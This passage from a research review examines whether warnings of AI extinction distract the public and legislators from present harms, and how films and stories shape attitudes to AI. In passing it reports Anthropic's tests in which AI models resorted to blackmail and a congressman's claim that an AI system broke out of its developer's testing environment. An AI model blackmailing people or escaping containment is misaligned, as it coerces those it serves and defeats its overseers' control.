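| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–10 | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
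| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Six of the seven differences for present harms are also positive, when they should be negative if the headlines had distracted people from those harms. Only one of those six is statistically significant after the adjustment.

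The exception is the 0.42 fall in the rated impact of present harms in the second study. The fall is small, about 5% of the scale's range, but it only just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it deserves to be taken seriously. It did not recur in the third study, where the reported figures imply that the true effect is probably between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4. Half the people in the second study were British and everyone in the third was American, so there could still be an effect only in Britain.

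Participants also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe and thought the present harms more likely, even when they had just read about extinction. They rated the two as about equal in impact.

These are good experiments, and they are strong evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about bias or misinformation. But reading five headlines takes a minute or two, whereas a film or a long scenario can absorb someone for hours (the next section covers experiments on films and stories). People also answered straight after reading, so we can learn little from these experiments about the effect of months of news coverage.

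The evidence is also limited because people who rate risks separately don't have to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to rank risks and invited them to sign a petition, but they based their conclusion about the distraction hypothesis on the separate ratings. Hoes worded this finding carefully in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that talking about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones.

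### Longer texts and a public talk

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether human-like wording, such as saying that a model "thinks", changes opinions of AI. Their 815 American participants, none with a background in computing, answered questions before and after reading a packet of three articles. Four of the packets explained either language models or recommendation systems neutrally, with or without human-like wording.

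The remaining packet, which the researchers called "Doomsday", went to 97 people. It contained excerpts from an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a news report on the warnings AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave as he left Google, and Anthropic's account of tests in which AI models resorted to blackmail.

After reading the packet, people's average rating of AI's effect on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85 on a five-point scale, where higher numbers are more positive. Their confidence in safety testing fell from 2.17 to 1.85. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data on societal impact were about 147,000 times more probable if the packet had an effect than if it had none, and the data on safety testing were about 37 times more probable.

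Human-like wording, by contrast, had little effect. When the researchers pooled the neutral packets, the evidence favoured no meaningful effect of wording on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. People seem to respond far more to a text's claims about AI than to whether its verbs make AI sound human.

Agreement with statements about humans losing control of AI fell in the Doomsday group, from 3.21 to 3.07, a result Hou and colleagues treat as inconclusive. But they used different statements before and after the reading, and agreement fell more in every neutral group, by 0.29 to 0.75. The later statements were probably harder to agree with. The Doomsday group ended up more worried about losing control than the other readers, a difference that its before-and-after scores alone don't show.

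The study offers only indirect evidence on whether warnings of catastrophe distract people from present harms. An index of whether AI will match or replace human workers stood at 0.20 both before and after people read the Doomsday packet, so reading about catastrophe did not make them dismiss that prospect. But the index measures what people expect and prefer, and someone can expect AI to replace teachers without being troubled by it. The packet also covered nearer problems, including Hinton's fear that AI would flood the internet with false information.

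In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a public lecture at Harvard University on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then challenged him with questions and counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared 89 people's answers from before and after the event. The respondents' median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

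The 20-point rise in the median makes the change sound larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers used the middle of each range as the estimate, so the median could jump 20 points when a few people near the middle moved up one range. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people did not change their answer. The 15 people who knew little about the subject were the most likely to move; nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

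The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title. Even before the talk, their median estimate was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey. Kestin and Soares had told them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may have raised their estimates. About 180 people attended, and 40 of those who filled in the first questionnaire skipped the second. If unpersuaded listeners were more likely to leave early, the figures overstate the talk's effect.

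The study also had no control group, such as people who heard a lecture on another subject. Some of the rise may have occurred because listeners wanted to give the answer the speaker hoped for, although the questionnaires were anonymous. The speaker was also a co-author of the study. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these problems. Their results make it plausible that a sustained argument can raise newcomers' estimates of existential risk. But Kestin and Soares did not ask about present harms, so the results don't show whether concern about those fell.

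### When people have to choose

Campaigners for stricter AI regulation have a practical reason to ask which risks move people most. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly selected messages and chose the most and least compelling.

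Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, which were also the most consistent. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most of the groups studied, although people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth of the six.

The message test's result would be surprising if catastrophe were crowding out everything else in people's minds. Trippenbach and colleagues, who say they are worried about extinction themselves, draw a lesson nearly opposite to the critics'. They think warnings of extinction have failed to hold the public's attention, and they recommend talking about work and family to build support for regulation that would also reduce the larger risks. They suggest the warnings failed because people avoid reminders of death and struggle to relate to a danger unlike anything in their own lives. The test measured only which messages people preferred,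 so it can't establish whether these explanations are right.

The method also can't show how worried anyone is, because it measures only relative appeal. If every message became twice as persuasive, the scores would stay the same. Trippenbach and colleagues cite various polls in which around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. In their own survey of five countries, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs. These figures come from different questions, but they suggest that people can be about as worried about the two when asked separately and still choose jobs when they have to pick. Three messages are also a small sample of what anyone could say about extinction, and a single message can lower a topic's average, as a poorly received line about an AI therapist did for mental health.

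The same paper includes data on Google searches for "AI regulation", which stayed close to zero through the extinction statement of 2023 and the international summit on AI safety that followed. Searches rose in late August 2025, when newspapers reported on the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. Trippenbach and colleagues explain this partly by availability, since a parent can easily picture such a death. But the timing alone can't establish what prompted people to search.

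### Agendas and money

Even if warnings of AI catastrophe do not distract individuals from present harms, they could still distract institutions, because newspapers have limited front pages, foundations have fixed budgets, and legislatures can debate only so many bills. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, argued in 2023 that playing down existing harms in favour of hypothetical ones shifts resources and legislative attention. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of the risks of treating AI as human, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) accept that the headline experiments weigh against distraction in individuals, but regard its effect on agendas, funding and regulators as an open question.

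In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break the institutional argument into steps. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, allows technology executives to dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies turn public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI systems that don't exist yet. The next is that these effects draw attention away from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it has occurred, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would take anything away from work on present harms.

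They accept that investment soared. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But they think the success of ChatGPT explains the investment more simply, and also explains why more people began to worry about extinction. They also find it odd to credit the influence of AI executives to their warnings, since executives have long been influential in other industries, and tobacco and energy companies usually played risks down.

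Swoboda and colleagues' main legislative example is California in 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing biased material from training data may do little to prevent a catastrophe, so a regulator with limited staff might have to choose between the two goals.

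Their reply refutes the claim that governments abandoned present harms, but few critics had claimed that much. It is weaker against the claim that governments did less than they otherwise would have. California might have passed more bills on current problems if nobody had spent months arguing about catastrophic ones, and the bills it did pass don't rule that out. Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk.

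The evidence on funding has the same problem. In August 2023, a few months after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years. Its previous grant, in 2021, was $570,000 over five years. The increase suggests that support for work on present harms did not collapse. But foundations often plan grants months ahead, and public interest in every aspect of AI was growing, so the grant might have been larger without the warnings.

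Some critics have changed their minds. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticizing exaggerated claims about AI, said when Hoes and Gilardi's paper came out that he had been wrong to fear that warnings of catastrophe would distract from present harms. He considered individual opinion and the coalitions that lobby governments separately, and thought the distraction had happened in neither. Since 2023, he said, people concerned with AI safety and those concerned with AI ethics had often benefited from each other's efforts, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

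### Voters and Congress in 2026

The United States offered something closer to a test in 2026, when warnings about advanced AI were frequent and elections were due in November. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, the effect of data centers on utility bills, and children's use of chatbots. Critics had expected catastrophe to displace these everyday concerns, and jobs and children were also the strongest themes in the message test a year earlier. Campaign themes measure public opinion only indirectly, because they reflect what candidates believe will win votes, though candidates spend heavily on learning what will.

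The most ambitious federal bills focused instead on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three that were before Congress in early December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act has the strictest release rule, as it would require developers to get approval before putting out an advanced model. None of the three had become law.

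So candidates talked to voters about jobs and children while some legislators drafted bills about dangerous models. A critic could fairly see this as a sign of institutional distraction, since Washington's agenda had moved but the public's concerns had not. But the three bills are a selection of proposals on frontier AI, and Congress had other AI proposals before it. For example, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) includes the NO FAKES Act, which would let people take action against unauthorised digital copies of their voice or likeness. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* explains that a draft of that act, another frontier proposal, also contained provisions on workforce training, fraud and data center energy use.

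It is also doubtful that speculative scenarios moved legislators. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the change in the policy debate to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. In July, when sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, another of the three bills, Representative Erin Houchin said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Trahan that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Harm that has already happened to a company's computers doesn't clearly belong to either side of the argument. Critics who asked politicians to concentrate on real incidents would have little reason to object to a bill that responds to one, even if its sponsors also fear something worse.

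Bargaining over state laws is a more concrete way that action on catastrophe could weaken protections against present harms. Many American rules on AI come from the states, and Congress could override them as part of a deal to pass a national law on frontier models. As drafted, the Great American AI Act would have overridden several state laws on frontier developers but left others in force, including those on companion chatbots, so the states' frontier safety rules were the ones at risk. The three bills from December would not override stronger state laws.

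By September, groups from the two camps were also lobbying together. Consumer Reports and the children's group Common Sense Media signed a letter to Senate leaders alongside the Future of Life Institute and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety (Americans for Responsible Innovation [ARI], 2026). The signatories asked for binding safety standards and independent audits for advanced AI, and urged Congress to let the states go further. This fits Narayanan's view that the two camps can help each other. But the signatories presented the rules on advanced AI as the minimum, and mentioned extra protections for children who use chatbots only among other measures that "deserve Congress's attention". That could reflect the reordering of priorities that critics feared, or just the fact that the letter was about a particular bill.

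Congress has so little time for votes that one AI bill could displace another. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor, including one that would require transparency and outside audits from developers of advanced AI. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing their leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. As long as leaders schedule no votes on AI bills, a bill on advanced AI can't displace another. WilmerHale expects AI to top the agenda of the Congress that meets in January 2027. If leaders then make time for a law on dangerous models while a bill on chatbots or deepfakes waits, records of who asked for that order and why would be better evidence that warnings of catastrophe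 distract from present harms than any opinion poll.

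## How films and stories affect attitudes to AI

Many people have watched films about dangerous machines since childhood, which exposes them to the idea for much longer than a few headlines do. Finn wrote in the New York Times that tales of killer robots are a dangerous way to think about AI, because stories influence decisions about how such systems should work. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter replied on the political science website Good Authority. They had tested the idea with a survey experiment on autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision.

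### The "killer robots" label

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and critics accuse the campaigners of frightening the public with images from films. Carpenter tested this accusation in a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans, which she described on Duck of Minerva, a blog about world politics. Half the participants answered a question about "weapons" in dry military language, and the other half answered one about "lethal robots". A second question mentioned either "autonomous weapons" or "killer robots". Nearly 40% of participants strongly opposed the weapons, and the wording made almost no difference.

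With 500 people in each group, a survey like this can miss a difference of up to about six percentage points. An average can also hide opposite reactions, because the label might scare some people and make others take the subject less seriously. Carpenter had wanted to test both possibilities. Still, her result counts against the claim that the label creates most of the opposition.

Arguments about autonomous weapons seem to affect attitudes more than the weapons' name does. The political scientist Michael Horowitz reported in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that support rises when researchers present the weapons as more necessary.

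Young and Carpenter later ran an experiment, also with a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. They asked participants which films and series they had seen from a list of hits that included several with killer robots. Half answered these questions before the ones about autonomous weapons, so that science fiction would be on their minds, and half answered them afterwards. Neither the order of the questions nor the "killer robots" label had a significant effect on the sample as a whole.

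Young and Carpenter found that only the keenest viewers of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and that their opposition was stronger if they had answered questions about films first. Few people in the whole sample mentioned science fiction when they explained their fears in their own words.

The result for keen viewers is partly correlational. Respondents were randomly assigned to answer the film questions first or later, so the prompt probably strengthened opposition among these viewers, although a finding in one subgroup is more likely to be a fluke than a finding in the whole sample. But keen viewers were not randomly assigned to spend years watching science fiction, so the films may not be why they were more opposed in the first place.

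People in both the experimental and comparison groups had already seen or heard of many such films, including *The Terminator*, so the experiment measured the effect of one more reminder. The lack of an overall effect could therefore mean that films shaped almost everyone's views long ago, or that they never mattered much. Experiments can show what a single exposure does, but measuring long immersion directly would require controlling what people watch for years, so researchers rely on surveys instead.

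### What one film or a few clips can do

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 29 students to watch *Robot & Frank*, in which an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia becomes friends with his service robot. Another 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a science fiction film from the same year with no robots. The students answered questions about robots that care for elderly people, on five-point scales, after the film and again about two weeks later.

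Students who saw the robot film had a much clearer idea of what such a robot could do, scoring a full point higher on the scale straight after the film and 0.97 points higher two weeks later. But they were not significantly more willing to use one. Their willingness was 0.16 points higher at first and 0.12 points higher later. With so few students, the true effect on willingness straight after the film could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of a third of a point to a rise of two-thirds.

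Appel and colleagues still argue that the film increased acceptance indirectly. Students who saw it had a clearer idea of the robot. Those with a clearer idea felt that such robots fitted better with their own principles, and those who felt this were more willing to use one. Multiplying the estimates for these three links gives a gain of about 0.30 points.

However, random assignment supports only the first link. For example, students who already liked robots may have found it easier to imagine uses for them, which would produce the second link without the film. Appel and colleagues also suggest that a clearer idea of a robot carer may put some people off, which could cancel out the gain. Their experiment makes it plausible, but doesn't establish, that a friendly film can make people more willing to accept robots. They also expect that a film about dangerous technology might have the opposite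 effect.

There is better evidence that dark stories can change political attitudes, though it comes from stories about tyranny. Jones and Paris (2018), in *It’s the End of the World and They Know It*, ran three experiments with about 970 people, mostly students. In each experiment, one group read an extract from *The Hunger Games*, a novel in which young people rebel against a cruel government, and watched scenes from the film. A control group saw nothing. The third group differed:

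| Experiment | Participants | What the third group saw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 272 adults | An extract and scenes from *Divergent*, another dystopian story |
| 2 | About 400 students | Violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* films |
| 3 | About 290 students | News reports and footage of violent protests in Thailand |

Participants rated, on a scale from 0 to 100, how justified various actions are against a government that people see as unjust. Across the three experiments, the average rating for armed rebellion was 27 in the *Hunger Games* group and 20 in the control group. For violent protest, the averages were 27 and 21. Ratings of peaceful civil disobedience did not rise.

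In their summary for Good Authority, Jones and Paris describe the typical increase as seven to eight percentage points. These are points on the slider, not an increase in the share of people who supported violence. The average answer was still much closer to "never justifiable" than to "always justifiable".

The *Fast and Furious* scenes had no significant effect on support for violence, and the Thai news had little effect. Jones and Paris conclude that the story's lesson changed people's attitudes, since violence on screen alone did not. The evidence from the third experiment is weaker. The *Hunger Games* group did not differ significantly from the control group on any of the five actions, although it did differ from the news group on violent protest. Jones and Paris also used one-tailed tests, which detect a difference only in the predicted direction, making statistical significance easier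 to reach.

People who already knew *The Hunger Games* did not respond detectably more to the new extract than other participants did, unlike the keen viewers in Young and Carpenter's survey. Jones and Paris also did not find that dystopian stories reduced trust in politicians, though many people suppose they do. The attitudes that changed were about what is right rather than what is likely. If stories about AI work the same way, a film might make people more willing to support drastic action against a dangerous system without making them think the danger is more likely. Nobody has shown this for AI, and an experiment to test it would need to measure both support for drastic action and how likely people think the danger is.

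### Years of watching science fiction

Surveys can cover years of viewing, but a survey taken on a single day can't rule out that people's attitudes to technology lead them to watch science fiction, rather than the other way around.

Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, reduced this problem by surveying the same people twice. They questioned 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again about six months later. Both times they asked how far people supported developing AI, funding research on it, or banning it. They then tested whether people's viewing habits in March predicted how their attitudes had changed by the autumn, since a later change in attitude can't have caused earlier viewing.

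Science fiction viewing did not predict support for AI in March or later changes in that support. People who often followed technology news did become more favourable to AI. When Brewer and colleagues asked people what first came to mind about AI, 11% mentioned science fiction, most often the *Terminator* films. They were no more opposed to AI than other respondents.

Viewing did predict a change in attitudes when combined with other habits. Heavier viewing went with a more favourable change among people who followed more technology news, and a less favourable one among people who talked more about technology with family, friends or colleagues. Perhaps the news makes people think of helpful robots and conversation makes them think of frightening ones, but the survey didn't record which films people watched or what they said about them. Adding these combinations to the analysis explained less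 than 1% more of the variation in people's later attitudes.

A study of change over six months would miss an effect that happened long before. A viewer who saw *The Terminator* at twelve and has distrusted machines ever since would already have distrusted them when the study began in March. The March answers might have revealed such an effect, but they showed no significant link with viewing either. One possible reason is that people who watch a lot of science fiction see friendly machines as well as murderous ones.

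Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,222 Americans in the spring of 2020 for *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, to examine whether people's beliefs about AI on screen match their beliefs about real AI. About 19% thought AI could take over the world, while 51% thought it could replace human jobs. People who said they got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to think AI could take over, but they were more likely to think it could replace jobs.

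People's beliefs were more closely related to how realistic they found the films. Among those who thought entertainment portrays AI realistically, 24% believed AI could take over the world, compared with 19% of those who disagreed. Nader and colleagues report this link as statistically significant, but a gap of that size between these two groups alone could easily be due to chance. The groups differed more on nearer-term problems. Those who found the portrayals realistic were less likely to think AI could replace jobs (54% against 69%) or carry out surveillance (45% against 59%).

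People who took films seriously were less likely to mention two present harms, which seems to give the distraction hypothesis a little support. However, Nader and colleagues asked people what AI can do, not what worried them, and those who found the films realistic were also much more optimistic about AI's future. Reverse causation is a particular problem here too, because someone who already believes that AI could take over the world has good reason to call a film about it realistic.

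### Stories that reach people who never watch them

Interviews can show how people use films when they think about AI. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest who were not studying science or technology. The students described the best and worst futures they could imagine and, in a separate part of the interview, the future they expected. Half the interviews took place in 2021–22, before the release of ChatGPT, and half in 2024–25.

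Most students found bad futures easier to describe than good ones. They often borrowed a plot from *Terminator* or *The Matrix*, and sometimes just gave the title. Their descriptions of good futures tended to be short and vague, such as better healthcare or robots that do the washing-up. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap" and blame it on a shortage of detailed stories about good futures. One student said such stories are scarce because a future where everyone is happy offers less drama.

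Although the students could picture a disaster, most thought the films contained some truth but exaggerated it greatly. They tended to put the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. Six of the 60 called science fiction entirely unrealistic, and two called it highly realistic. A few had reacted against the gloom and become more positive about AI. This is some evidence against the idea that people judge a future likely because they can picture it easily, although the students may have wanted to seem sensible to an interviewer.

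Vicsek and Pinter are more worried that films influence which problems people think about. The students they interviewed, especially in the earlier round, said little about problems such as biased software. The later group relied less on films and more on their own experience with tools such as ChatGPT, and paid more attention to misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions. But AI had changed a great deal between the two rounds, so the students' answers might have changed in the same way without any films. Asking people to imagine a "very negative future" also encourages them to describe a catastrophe.

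Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without being prompted, though only 15 said they liked it. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Others had picked up the idea of a robot takeover from friends or from jokes on the internet. Surveys that compare viewers with non-viewers may therefore underestimate the influence of films, because non-viewers can absorb the same ideas second-hand. However, a student who cites *The Matrix* to describe a fear may have got the fear from somewhere else.

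### Lessons from two disaster films

Researchers have also surveyed people around the release of individual films about other dangers. About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television drama about a nuclear attack on the American Midwest, when ABC broadcast it in November 1983. Supporters and opponents of nuclear weapons both expected it to change public opinion. William Adams and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after the broadcast for a 1986 paper subtitled *The Unexpected Results of a Televised Drama*, and found little change in their views on nuclear weapons and defence.

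Most viewers presumably already knew that a nuclear war would be terrible, so the film may have taught them little. It had also received heavy publicity in advance, which may have changed some people's minds before the first survey. A comparison of the two surveys would miss any such change.

*The Day After Tomorrow*, released in May 2004, shows climate change bringing on a new ice age within days. Anthony Leiserowitz found that 83% of Americans who had seen it were worried about global warming, compared with 72% of those who had not. Part of that gap may exist because people who were already worried were more likely to see the film. Only about a tenth of American adults saw it in the cinema, and Leiserowitz found no clear shift in national opinion. A film can affect the people who see it without noticeably changing the results of a national poll.

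In Britain, Thomas Lowe and colleagues gave questionnaires to cinema audiences before and after they saw a film. Viewers came out more concerned about climate change but less likely to believe that it would cause extreme events. The researchers thought viewers had found it hard to separate the science from the drama. The drop in belief does not fit the criticism that films make disasters seem more likely than they are. It is also a problem for makers of warning films, since an implausible plot may discredit the real danger behind it.

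Greater concern may also fade within months. Rachel Howell followed people who saw *The Age of Stupid*, a 2009 film in which a man in the ruined world of 2055 looks back at the failure to stop climate change. They were more concerned and more motivated to act straight after the film, but these effects had disappeared when she questioned them 10 to 14 weeks later. The students who watched *Robot & Frank* still had their clearer idea of a robot after two weeks. People may remember a film's images for longer than they feel the worry it causes, although nobody has compared the two over the same period.

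### Stories about a person's own life

A film shows how an event affects its characters, and viewers have to work out what the same event would mean for them. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested software that helps people do this. A participant first answers questions about their life. An AI system uses the answers to write the opening of a story in which some event affects the participant. The participant then continues the story for six or seven minutes while the system suggests the next few words, which they can accept or ignore.

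The first experiment, with 1,007 participants, dealt with cuts to science funding. In the personalised stories, people had to wait 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. The second experiment, with 894 participants, dealt with a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted everyday life. In each experiment, one comparison group read an expert-written story, or vignette, on the same topic, and another used the software to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

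The table shows how much higher people who wrote personalised stories scored than each comparison group. The differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary. A difference of 0.36 would put the average story-writer above roughly 64% of the comparison group. "Closeness" means how concrete and personally relevant the issue felt.

| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite security |
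|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | Expert vignette | +0.36 | +0.38 |
| Closeness | Unrelated writing | +0.80 | +0.90 |
| Support for the policy | Expert vignette | +0.16 | +0.54 |
| Support for the policy | Unrelated writing | +0.10 (not significant) | +0.67 |

The effect on how close the danger felt was almost the same in both experiments, but the effect on support was more than three times as large for satellites as for science funding. Making a danger feel close is evidently not enough to change what people want done about it.

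Ashkinaze and colleagues think that people already had firmer opinions about science funding. It had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years, and political ideology better predicted people's views on it. In the first experiment, personalised stories increased support for science funding among people who knew little about the subject, but had almost no effect on the others. If this explanation is right, stories about AI should change fewer minds as people hear more about it and settle on a view.

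The experiments differed in other ways, though. Ashkinaze and colleagues measured support for satellite security with seven questions and support for science funding with only two, one of which asked how much American science had benefited the participant. The vignettes were also quite different. The vignette in the first experiment was a hopeful story about a girl whose doctors had cured her cancer, while the personalised stories were about delayed treatment. That comparison therefore tested a frightening story against an encouraging one, as well as a personal story against an impersonal one.

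The details that made the stories vivid also made some people doubt them. The 14-month wait was among the features participants most often praised and most often criticised. Of the people with substantive complaints about the satellite story, 37% found it implausible, and one called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Others said they became so absorbed in their own predicament that they stopped thinking about public policy. A politician using such a story to win support for a law would need to show how the law could have prevented the predicament.

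Participants answered the questions straight after writing, so the results don't show whether the issue still felt close a week later. Ashkinaze and colleagues also didn't ask how likely participants thought an attack on satellites was. A participant could have found a day without card payments or navigation much easier to imagine and still thought it would probably never come.

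## Does working with scenarios improve foresight?

Designers, planners and forecasters often use scenarios to find problems early, whether or not the stories change anyone's opinions. For them, a scenario is useful if it helps people foresee a wider range of possibilities or predict more accurately. Researchers have mostly tested these two benefits in separate studies, with more encouraging results for the first.

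### Noticing more kinds of harm

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, tested whether short stories help people think of ways a health product could go wrong. They recruited 45 people through university mailing lists and community forums and randomly assigned them to three groups of 15. Everyone filled in part of a model card, a document that describes an AI system's purpose and risks. Each person had to describe at least two good and two bad uses of a system.

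One group did this after a short tutorial. Another group also read two five-sentence stories about a product, one where it helped someone and one where it did harm. The products included software that infers stress from video of a person's face, and a system that constantly listens to older people with dementia. The last group read the stories and then spent about 15 minutes in an online discussion room, where AI characters playing a moderator and two experts talked about the product and participants could join in.

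Zhao and colleagues sorted the harms people described into 17 types, such as privacy violations, stereotyping and economic loss. They then measured how widely each group's answers were spread, using Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of answers that fall into one type, and Σ means adding up the results for all the types. Suppose a group gives eight answers. If all eight are about privacy, p is 1 and log₂ 1 is 0, so the entropy is 0. If four are about privacy and four about stereotyping, each share is ½ and log₂ ½ is −1, so the entropy is ½ + ½ = 1. Eight answers spread evenly over four types have an entropy of 2. If three types get four, two and two answers, the entropy is 1.5. The highest possible entropy with 17 types is log₂ 17, or about 4.09.

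The last column of the table converts each score into the number of equally common types that would produce the same entropy.

| Group | Harms described | Types covered, out of 17 | Entropy | Equivalent number of equally common types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No story | 62 | 7 | 2.33 | 5.0 |
| Stories only | 69 | 10 | 2.93 | 7.6 |
| Stories and discussion | 68 | 17 | 3.70 | 13.0 |

People described between four and five harms each on average with or without the stories, but the stories made their answers more varied. In the group without stories, 79% of the answers were about three types of harm: damage to health or well-being, loss of a service or benefit, and loss of privacy. The stories also widened the range of benefits people described, so they did not simply make people more pessimistic.

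The discussion group's high score is hard to interpret because its members spent longer on the subject, and the AI experts may have mentioned harms that participants then wrote down. The other two groups are easier to compare, although the tutorial for people who read stories had five extra slides about using stories to think about harms. The gain between those two groups was smaller, from seven types to ten.

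The sample was also small, and most participants studied or worked in computing and related fields. Zhao and colleagues report very strong statistical significance, with test statistics in the hundreds, which groups of 15 people could hardly produce. The researchers probably treated thousands of computer-generated resamples of the answers as if each were new data.

Sorting the answers was partly a matter of opinion. The two coders' agreement on harms was 0.44, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Seven types of harm appeared only in the discussion group, but three of them appeared in only one answer each, so a different coder could easily have reached a lower total.

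Even with perfect coding, a wider spread of harms is not necessarily a more accurate list. A far-fetched harm raises entropy as much as a likely one. If the main dangers of these products are lost privacy and bad medical outcomes, the group without stories had sensible priorities. Some of the variety also came from harms that have little to do with monitoring someone's health, such as the biased hiring software and sexually explicit deepfakes that people in the story groups brought up.

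Zhao and colleagues built on the Black Mirror Writers Room, a classroom exercise that the computing researchers Shamika Klassen and Casey Fiesler described in 2022. Students take an existing technology, imagine how it might develop, and pitch an episode of *Black Mirror*, a television series about technologies with disturbing consequences. The exercise is a form of design fiction in which students invent the future themselves, much as Finn recommends. They have to work out who would use the technology and whom it would hurt. The format also steers them towards dark and surprising outcomes, because ordinary harms would make a dull episode. Teachers who want students to notice ordinary harms may need to ask for them separately.

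### Stories written by the public

Companies and governments usually ask experts to list the harms a technology could cause. In *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) instead asked a wider group to write stories about how AI that generates text, images and video could damage the news. They recruited three groups of European Union residents: people who follow the news, people who write or create content for a living, and people who work in information technology.

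Participants first read about what this kind of AI can do, where it fails and how it is developing. They then wrote a story of about 300 words, set five years ahead in their own country, with a main character from their own group. The researchers asked for stories that were creative, specific, believable and plausible, and offered a £2 bonus for the best 10%. They also blocked pasting into the text box to discourage chatbot use. Afterwards, participants suggested ways to prevent the harm in their story and said whether a law requiring labels on AI-generated content would have changed the plot.

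The researchers collected 156 stories and discarded 37 that were off the subject or looked machine-written. In the remaining 119 they identified 50 kinds of harm, which they grouped into ten themes. Misinformation, job losses and political polarisation came up in all three groups, probably because people had already heard about them in public debate. Other harms depended on who was writing:

- People who follow the news wrote most about well-being and whether they could trust what they read. They did not mention clickbait or a lack of fact-checking, which both other groups did.
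- Content creators wrote in the most detail about the quality of journalism. Their stories included nothing about security or about people losing control to machines.
- Technology workers wrote about hacking and loss of control over AI, but not about addiction.

Copyright appeared only in stories by people who follow the news. Content creators have the most to lose from AI companies using their work without permission, but they raised the subject only when the researchers later asked about remedies. A single story has room for only a few harms, so writers may leave out some they know about.

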